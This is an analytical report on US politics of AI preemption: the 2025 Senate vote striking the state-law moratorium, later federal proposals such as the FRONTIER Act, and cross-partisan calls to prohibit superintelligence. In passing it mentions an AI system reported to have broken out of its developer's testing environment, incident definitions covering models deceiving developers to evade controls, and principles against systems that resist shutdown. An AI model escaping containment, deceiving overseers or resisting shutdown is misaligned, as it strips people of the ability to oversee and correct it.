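Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Donald Trump's budget bill. AI safety advocates, religious conservatives and populists had all opposed the moratorium, and its defeat is their alliance's clearest success so far. The contest was much closer than the final count suggests. About six Republican senators decided it, and they hardly mentioned catastrophic risk among their reasons.

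### The clause in the House bill

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. That day, Sullivan (2025) warned in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that one line in it could wipe out dozens of state AI laws. The line, in a section that otherwise dealt with new computer systems for the Commerce Department, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any existing or future law that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". This last term was broad and would include software for scoring job applicants. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) found only narrow exceptions, including for laws that applied to everyone and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

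Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill, but in early June she admitted that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases* quotes her warning that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and promised to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so Republican leaders had to take her seriously.

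### A condition on broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation to pass the bill, and the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to provisions that directly concern the budget. The House's plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have broken the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired, released a version that withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI.

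The new version gave Republicans another reason to object. The money came from a $42.45 billion programme to extend internet access, to which the bill would add $500 million. Cruz maintained that the condition covered only the new $500 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in a 26 June memo for the Institute for Law & AI that a court would most likely apply it to the whole programme. The same day, senators told reporters that the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, had reopened her review of the clause. On 27 June she let the clause stay in the bill as long as the condition covered only the new money (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)).

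By then Cruz's ban had become a condition on the $500 million, and a state could keep its AI laws by turning down its share. Opponents argued that a state accepting any of the money might later lose its older grants as well. They had some grounds for this, because the final version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let a Commerce Department official take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the terms, and did not limit this to the new money.

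### Republicans who objected

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first senators to say "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". Hawley told NOTUS that he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights", and that states should be able to protect people's personal data and artists' work. By 12 June, Rand Paul of Kentucky had joined Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee in opposing the proposal (Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025)).

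Blackburn had a Tennessee law to defend, the ELVIS Act, which forbids people to use AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission. On 18 June, she and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, held a joint briefing against the moratorium with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington state (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025)). A week later, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul asked John Thune, the Republican majority leader, to drop the provision (PYMNTS (2025)). The Texas Tribune (2025) also counted Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent Republican opponents.

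Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors sent their letter to congressional leaders on 27 June. They cited laws their states had already passed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI. They also complained that Congress was burying the clause without a proper public debate. The day before, Sanders had told Adams that states could not wait ten years to ban AI child pornography (Adams 2025, *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*).

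Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wrote her own open letter asking the Senate to remove the clause. She said the moratorium would undo a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. The letter put her at odds with both of Texas's U.S. senators, Cruz and John Cornyn. Her husband, Ken Paxton, was running for Cornyn's seat, though The Dallas Express notes that she did not mention the race. There is no sign that her letter changed either senator's mind.

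### The five-year compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new version that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The ELVIS Act would have survived, according to Arizona Mirror (2025), and Blackburn said she was "pleased".

Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could ask a court to decide what that meant. Cantwell said the amendment did nothing to protect children and gave AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits. Common Sense Media (2025) complained on Monday that Blackburn and Cruz had written the new language "without our input" and urged senators to reject it.

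The populist right attacked the deal on the same day. At eight that morning, Mike Davis, a lawyer for Trump who runs a conservative advocacy group, phoned Steve Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*, according to The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. On the show, Davis urged listeners to call their senators and reject what he called "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Bannon and others also contacted Blackburn's office, Woolf reports.

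Late on Monday Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She warned that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). She then filed an amendment with Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins to strike the whole section (Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)).

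When the amendment came up in the middle of the night, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including Communist China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and transgender groups, but left out Bannon, Davis and the 17 Republican governors.

### Why 99 to 1 hides the real margin

Before the vote, Cruz withdrew the compromise, said that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Cruz then voted to strike his own provision, as did every other Republican except Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

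Tillis had just announced his retirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, explains in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. The Senate record fits this, since he had also voted no on the six previous roll calls. His vote is poor evidence that any senator still wanted the moratorium.

The outcome depended on how many Republicans opposed the moratorium while it still had a chance. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus favoured striking it, so four Republicans were enough to remove it.

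| Republican senator | Evidence of opposition before the vote | Position on the five-year version |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Letter to Thune, 25 June (PYMNTS) | Opposed |
| Rand Paul | Opposed by 12 June (Privacy Daily); letter to Thune | No sign that he changed his mind |
| Ron Johnson | Among the most ardent opponents by 27 June (The Texas Tribune) | Opposed |
| Jerry Moran | Likely to vote against, 30 June (Arizona Mirror) | Probably opposed |
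| Susan Collins | Co-sponsored the amendment to strike, 30 June (Nextgov) | Unclear before that evening |
| Marsha Blackburn | Letter to Thune, 25 June | Agreed to it on 29 June, rejected it on 30 June |

If these six had voted as expected and no other Republican had joined them, the Senate would have struck the moratorium by 53 to 47. If three of the six had instead voted to keep it, the vote would have tied and the moratorium would probably have survived. As far as the record shows, at least 46 of the 52 Republicans who voted to strike had not taken a clear public stand against the moratorium. If they had voted to keep it, they would have annoyed governors and parents' groups, and the moratorium would still have been struck.

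The count of six is an estimate. Others may have objected in private, and Rick Scott of Florida would say only that he "likes states' rights". But a reporter quoted by Mowshowitz counted just three likely Republican no votes after Blackburn walked away from the deal, few enough that Cruz might still have won on a tie. Davis replied that there were more than three.

The table also leaves doubt about how much depended on Blackburn. Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Moran could have defeated the five-year version without her if all four had held firm and every Democrat had joined them. But Cruz, who had been counting votes, thought he had enough. Her reversal probably turned a vote that either side could have won into a certain defeat for Cruz.

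### What brought the moratorium down

The Democrats supplied all but four of the votes that the amendment needed. Jeff Merkley of Oregon attacked the clause on the Senate floor as early as 3 June, and Cantwell and Markey filed their own amendment to remove it. Accounts tend to pass over the Democrats because everyone expected them to vote that way.

The case for Bannon's influence rests mostly on timing. Blackburn was pleased with the deal on Sunday, the *War Room* campaign began on Monday morning, and she had dropped the deal by Monday night. In a news story reposted as TechYes' *Senate drops AI moratorium budget bill*, The Verge attributed her reversal mainly to Bannon and Davis. Much of the detail comes from the two men and Grace Chong of *War Room*, who all benefit from this account. Blackburn did not credit them in her statement, though her reference to "conservatives" is what one would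 expect if she had been hearing from Bannon's audience. Without Bannon and Davis, she might well have kept to the deal, and the result would have depended on four senators with no vote to spare.

Child-safety groups were pressing Blackburn on the same day, with arguments closer to the ones she used. She had long sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, so it mattered to her when Common Sense Media announced that the exemptions did not work. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits consumer and children's groups with spreading the earlier warning about the $42 billion in broadband money, which brought closer scrutiny from the parliamentarian. If the child-safety groups had endorsed the compromise, Blackburn could have told Bannon's listeners that it protected children. Both pressures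 reached her within hours, so their effects cannot be separated.

Blackburn got involved because of the music industry. The ELVIS Act gave her a specific law to protect, and without it Cruz might not have needed a deal with her. But the compromise spared the act, so the industry's main complaint cannot explain why she changed her mind a second time.

The governors had less visible effect on the Senate than might be expected from so many. Their 17 states had 32 Republican senators, of whom only Blackburn and Hawley had clearly opposed the moratorium before the vote, and both had done so before the governors wrote. Blackburn's governor signed the letter on Friday, but she still made the deal on Sunday. When she told the Senate whom the compromise had failed to protect, she did name governors first, then state legislators, attorneys general and worried members of the House. Without the governors'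 letter, the moratorium would probably still have lost, but by a narrower margin, because Republicans would have had less political cover for opposing Cruz.

Greene's threat mattered because the House had to approve the Senate's version of the bill, which it did by 218 to 214 on 3 July (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*). Two more Republican defections would have tied the vote and defeated the bill. Even if Cruz had won in the Senate, Greene and one colleague could have forced Republican leaders to choose between the moratorium and Trump's tax cuts.

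Trump did not publicly defend the moratorium. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz (Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*). On the Senate floor, Cruz said that Trump had privately called the five-year deal "a terrific agreement". But Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reports that Trump never said anything specific about the ban. The six Republicans could therefore oppose it without defying him. A single post from Trump supporting the deal might have won back the three votes Cruz needed. After the hoax posts of September 2026, no Republican could count on Trump to stay silent again.

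The technology companies also fought less hard than they could have. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Leicht argues that the tech right backed away once the moratorium attracted wide attention and looked likely to fail. Davis's account of Sacks lobbying Trump suggests that the tech right did fight for it, at least in private.

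### What safety groups did

Safety organisations worked against the moratorium for most of June. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its comparison of the House and Senate versions within days of the Senate text's release. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI risks, including catastrophic ones, helped lead a letter to Congress on 27 June from well over a hundred organisations. The signers ranged from the NAACP and a teachers' union to the Institute for Family Studies and the Minnesota Family Council. The letter focused on sexualised chatbots, deepfake pornography and scams. It mentioned protection for whistleblowers, which safety advocates value, but not the possibility that AI could escape human control.

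No contemporary account credits an AI safety group with changing a Republican senator's vote. The groups' analysis may have helped others argue against the moratorium, since the warning about broadband money depended on a close reading of the text. Without the AI safety groups, the Democrats, the child-safety groups and the populists would still have opposed the moratorium, and it would probably have failed.

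The Republican dissenters in the Senate talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Others worried about their states' existing laws and broadband grants. Greene came closest to the safety advocates' argument when she said nobody knew what AI could do in ten years. A group of hardline conservatives similarly told Senate Republicans that Congress "does not fully understand the implications" of AI (*Technology GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025)). Both argued from uncertainty about a fast-moving technology, which is a good reason to keep state laws, but neither predicted a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who does fear one, concluded in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that the decisive opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about".

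The five-year compromise offered something to parents and musicians but almost nothing to people worried about catastrophic risk. It would have suspended state laws that imposed design, performance or documentation requirements specifically on AI models. A transparency law like the one Doug Fiefia later proposed in Utah would have been unenforceable for five years in any state that took the money. Safety advocates kept the chance to pass such laws because Blackburn and her allies rejected the compromise even though it met many of their own demands.

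## Republican state officials and the later attempts to override state laws

The Senate voted in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws, but the administration and its allies in Congress soon tried again to override those laws. Their first attempts offered the states little in return. From June 2026, House members of both parties proposed federal safety rules in exchange for limits on what states could require of AI developers. Opponents of preemption then had to decide what terms they would accept.

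### The defence bill of 2025

In November 2025, House Republicans considered using the annual defence bill to override state AI laws. The administration had already been pressing Congress for months to override them, according to NIADA, a car dealers' association that followed the dispute.

On 25 November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to reject any moratorium on state AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). The next day NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, complained that supporters were promoting preemption "in the name of online safety for children" when it would stop states from protecting them. Child safety had been the opponents' best argument in July, and supporters of preemption were now using it too.

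Republican leaders dropped the clause before any recorded vote, so there is no count of the Republicans who opposed it. Democratic opposition alone may have been enough to block the clause, since Democrats could have held up the bill in the Senate.

### Pressure without a statute

Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and on withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. States risked losing only the money left over after paying for internet connections. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that the commerce secretary and other federal officials decide which laws count as onerous. Ted Cruz had tried and failed to get a similar condition on broadband money through Congress that summer.

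The think tank calls the order probably unconstitutional and a reversal of the conservative position on states' rights. It notes that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, reacted with alarm to early reports of the order. DeSantis had a direct interest because he had just proposed state AI legislation that included parental controls on chatbots. Five associations of state and local officials, including state legislators and mayors, objected in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* that Trump had ignored their work and made federal funding uncertain.

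Colorado shows that the administration could get a state AI law changed without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any judge ruled, the legislature rewrote the law, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Alan Butler's group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had had doubts about the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have made him act sooner.

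In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for a federal AI law. According to the National Law Review, it would let states enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. States could also decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI, but they could not regulate AI development. These exceptions address many of the complaints Republicans had made in July 2025, but the framework would still deny safety advocates the state laws they care about most. A draft bill from Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, would likewise have preempted state laws on the risks of the most advanced models.

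On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement relies on implied preemption, under which a state law gives way if it conflicts with a federal scheme, even though Congress never said so. The commission used Colorado's AI Act as its example. EPIC objected, as it had to the executive order. A policy statement tells companies how an agency interprets the law, but a judge can disagree with it. The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

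### Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah

Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, wrote a bill that combined what safety advocates want with what family-policy groups want. It covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation. A company whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan.

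Fiefia's AI bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in Utah's Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia says he withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, because sponsors often withdraw bills that are not going to pass. Other senators may have had their own objections, but the letter is the most likely reason for the defeat, because it left Fiefia no way to win White House support by amending the bill.

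Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, and won the 23 June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many things can decide a local primary, and this one took place almost three months before Trump's hoax posts. Still, the result counts against the idea that a Republican who opposes the White House on AI will lose his next primary.

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, was more careful. At a Washington event that February, he supported the administration's aim of American AI dominance but defended states' right to regulate, as Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) reports. His main concern was the harm new technologies do to minors. He could hold that position without fighting for a bill like Fiefia's, since the White House had already promised to leave child protection to the states.

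### Federal ceilings and floors

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling forbids states to go beyond the federal rule. The 2025 moratorium would have set a ceiling when there were hardly any federal AI rules, since Congress had passed no general ones.

Suppose Congress gave AI companies 30 days to report a dangerous incident and Utah gave them 15. If the federal rule were a ceiling, a company could take the full 30 days in Utah. If it were a floor, the company would have to report within 15 days in Utah, and within 30 days in a state that allowed 60.

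Real laws are harder to rank, because a state might require faster reports than the federal law but cover fewer kinds of incident. Somebody would have to decide which law was stricter, and a company could challenge every such decision in court.

A floor also gives the industry much less of what it wants. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that the aim was a "harmonized national approach". He mentioned states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it, Keith reports. This conflict is a real problem that a floor would not solve. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association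 assumes would follow, Broadband Breakfast notes.

### An offer of federal safety rules

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk and submit to outside audits, and prohibited them from retaliating against whistleblowers. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

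Safety groups refused the offer, including those that work most with Republicans. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum. His group began running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before the draft came out.

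Democrats in Congress were divided. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), although three Democrats had helped launch it. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They expected the technology industry to use the freeze in court against state laws that Congress had not meant to touch. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was also wary, but because it disliked strict requirements on companies.

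The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. Preemption now covered only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The federal rules were more detailed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how they would work:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.
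- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also publish a plan for catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion in such spending would hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether the plan is good enough.
- The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on fresh evidence.

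The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. That threshold is far below human extinction, so a company could not avoid the duties by arguing that extinction is unlikely. But the bill would treat risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. MIRI could hardly accept that test, since it would let a company build superintelligence if the promised benefits were large enough.

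Trahan's updated version, from November, kept the structure but changed the federal standards from a maximum to a minimum that states could exceed. She has released only a summary, so the table leaves out details that depend on the full text.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws on the development of AI models | New duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only laws weaker than the federal bill |
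| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None in Trahan's summary | Not settled without the text |
| Developers' duties | Published risk plans, audits, whistleblower protection | Risk plans, audits, continuous outside review, emergency orders | The same approach, with wider incident reporting and checks on AI that helps build new AI |
| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Co-author | Had not signed on by 1 December |

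In December, Fiefia was still criticising a three-year freeze and attributing it to the FRONTIER Act, but that time limit comes from the June draft. The July version is narrower than the draft but has no time limit, so it would last until Congress changed it. It is also unclear whether the July version covers existing laws. It would stop states from imposing "new" obligations, but according to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at statutes that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

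### Who took the trade

Three House Republicans accepted federal safety duties in return for a uniform standard. Obernolte and Scott Franklin of Florida stressed that the duties would fall on a few very large companies. Erin Houchin of Indiana cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Her statement is rare evidence of a Republican legislator linking a real loss-of-control incident to a specific bill.

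Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far. The group endorsed the July bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Trahan's office. Trahan says the sponsors narrowed preemption in response to such criticism. She has an interest in saying so, but the text did change in the direction the critics wanted within two months, so opposing the first draft seems to have helped.

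The July bill looks acceptable by Steinhauser's test. It preempts state law on three subjects and imposes federal duties on the same three. It would also let the federal government suspend a dangerous model nationwide, which no state can do. Trahan's summary no longer lists whistleblower protection, but the preemption clause does not mention it either, so states could presumably still provide it. A safety advocate who thinks Congress will never pass strict rules without preemption could reasonably accept the bill.

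The case for refusing is mostly about enforcement. The Commerce Department would write the rules, license the outside reviewers and issue the emergency orders, and it answers to a president who has called the danger a hoax. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the duties to publish, audit and report, which would help if the department did nothing. But they could not issue emergency orders, and their legislatures could not fill gaps in the federal rules. Federal rules that set only a minimum would meet most of this objection, because states could still act.

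The bill would also separate the parts of Fiefia's Utah proposal that together made it useful to both partners. Utah could keep its child protection plan, but the federal government would take over the safety plan and the incident reports. Safety advocates could then no longer offer Republican state legislators a bill that served both causes.

Bannon's wing of the party has different reasons to be dissatisfied. The Humans First letter of May 2026 asked for government approval before release, but H.R. 9925 has no approval step and relies on reports, audits and an emergency power to intervene. A populist could reject the bill as too weak while a safety group accepted it as the best law available, which would split the partners. This had not been tested by early December 2026, because no floor vote in either chamber had forced them to choose.

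### The governors' principles

In October 2026 Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a bipartisan group of governors on AI with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana. Trump had just signed a voluntary accord with technology executives at a meeting that Moore called a "billionaire boys club", according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. The group is called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, which sounds much more like Trump's language than Moore's. Cox and Josh Stein, the Democratic governor of North Carolina, joined its leadership.

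The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), published on 22 November, introduced the council's principles. Moore said in the announcement that the governors agreed "humans must stay in control". They want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want developers to report serious incidents, according to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026). These requests are closer to the safety advocates' programme than the letter that 17 Republican governors sent in June 2025.

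However, the governors made some concessions on preemption. They would let the federal government deal with national and international risks from the development of AI while states govern its use and protect workers, consumers and children. The White House framework and H.R. 9925 divide authority in nearly the same way, and Fiefia would accept much the same division. Republican state officials have fought hard to keep their authority over chatbots and fraud. They may be more willing to give up authority over the training of advanced models, which most states have never tried to regulate.

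The governors endorsed no bill and urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. Townhall (2026) reports that they will judge each proposal by their association's existing principles of federalism. Two Republicans on a four-member council cannot commit the rest of their party's governors, of whom there will be only 20 after the midterms.

### The position in early December 2026

Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan AI bill before the end of the year. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and Butler did not expect one. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would amount to much. H.R. 9925 will expire with the present Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

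Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The new Democratic majority could pass her version in the House, but she would still need four Republican senators and Trump's signature. The federal floor in her version makes both harder to get. The White House wanted a federal AI law to end state rules on development, and her version would let the strictest of those rules stand. Trump dislikes strict requirements on companies, and this removes his main reason to sign a bill full of them.

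The groups that refused the June draft therefore have a choice they did not have in June. They can hold out for the floor and risk getting no federal law before 2029, or go back to something like the July bill while a Republican co-author is still interested. State laws remain in force in the meantime, so waiting hurts safety advocates less than it hurts the industry. It hurts them most if the next serious incident happens in a state without such a law, or if nobody has the power to stop a developer that needs stopping.

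Fiefia intends to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, when he will be a member of the chamber that stopped it. Utah legislators are also considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to keep companies from choosing lenient auditors. If the White House writes to Cullimore again, Utah's Republican senators will have to respond to a president who has since taken up the issue himself.

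## Joint calls to prohibit superintelligence

In 2025 and 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to get many of the people who had opposed preemption to agree on what they wanted instead. It published a one-sentence statement and a longer declaration, then held a conference in Washington. Each attracted well-known figures from the right, the left and the churches, and a good deal of press attention. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a law or an executive order against superintelligence.

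### The Statement of October 2025

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and there is "strong public buy-in". An introductory note lists reasons for concern, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction, and signers don't have to say which of them matter. According to the note, the aim is to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People with private doubts may speak up once they see that others share them, even if nobody has drafted a bill.

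Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster behind The Blaze, signed the letter. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, was among the best-known Democrats to sign. The religious signers included the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names no serving member of Congress, Trump official or head of a leading AI company. That doesn't prove that any of them refused, since people rarely announce that they declined to sign.

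The announcement also included comments from signers, which show that they understood the sentence in different ways. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, explained what scientists would have to work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Kim objected to a race without "clear and morally informed parameters". Stuart Russell, another leading researcher, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

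All four can support the same sentence because neither of its conditions holds today. If researchers learned to control superintelligence, Bengio might support building it, while Moore would presumably still think it immoral. Their agreement, which could last for years, is the kind Cass Sunstein described, in which people reach the same conclusion without sharing reasons for it.

Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon reported on the Statement on its website, when the Statement had a little over 29,000 signatures. By late July 2026 it had 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

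### The Declaration of March 2026

The institute put much more work into its second text. It held several workshops, including one in Manhattan, and then brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The conference page lists participants from the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank), the American Civil Liberties Union, *War Room*, MIRI and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (Future of Life Institute). Attending did not commit any of these groups to the resulting text.

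The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies end up dominating such meetings because of their size and money. Joe Allen, who attended, was surprised by how quickly people agreed, and even the least popular position won the approval of 94 percent of attendees. But the institute had chosen everyone there, and the people most likely to object were absent, so the figure doesn't indicate how such a text would fare in a congressional committee. It is good evidence that conservatives and progressives who already distrust AI companies can agree with each other.

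The published text has 33 principles, but press accounts differ on the number. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, counted 33 under five headings, while TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an Agence France-Presse story, gave 34. The conference draft listed the principle on honesty about AI capabilities twice, which may explain the higher count.

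One of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the Statement's prohibition with the same two conditions. Others under the same heading would require an off-switch on powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown. The remaining headings cover monopolies, children and family life, personal liberty, and the legal responsibility of AI companies. Signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so signing does not commit them to every clause.

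Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim signed again, joined by the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had just over a hundred individual endorsers according to its first announcement, and 908 by late November 2026, along with 313 organisations. The signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, although the AI industry had been absent from the drafting.

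The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, did not sign, although the institute at first told The Verge that it had. The federation's Tech Institute, a separate body, did sign. It published its own statement, which supported "the spirit" of the principles and all five headings and added eight policies on matters such as collective bargaining and copyright. The statement did not mention superintelligence.

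The Future of Life Institute's announcement didn't mention the superintelligence clause either. It highlighted the principles that oppose legal personhood for AI and support labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives. In it, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies praised the Declaration for its benefits to families and workers. Allen recalled agreeing on positions about weapons, children and legal personhood. Catastrophic risk was in the text from the start, but it already received less attention than the rest. That April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the safety movement's new allies did not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

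### What the wording leaves open

Both texts avoid questions that would probably have lost them signatures. Neither names an agency to enforce the prohibition. Some conservatives fear giving any government broad power over AI, whereas MIRI wants governments to use such power extensively. Neither text mentions China, so people who would negotiate with Beijing could sign alongside people who would cut it off. The Declaration demands that developers bear legal liability but doesn't specify who could sue them, in which courts, or whether a federal law could override state liability rules. It also doesn't mention preemption of state AI laws, even though many signers had fought it.

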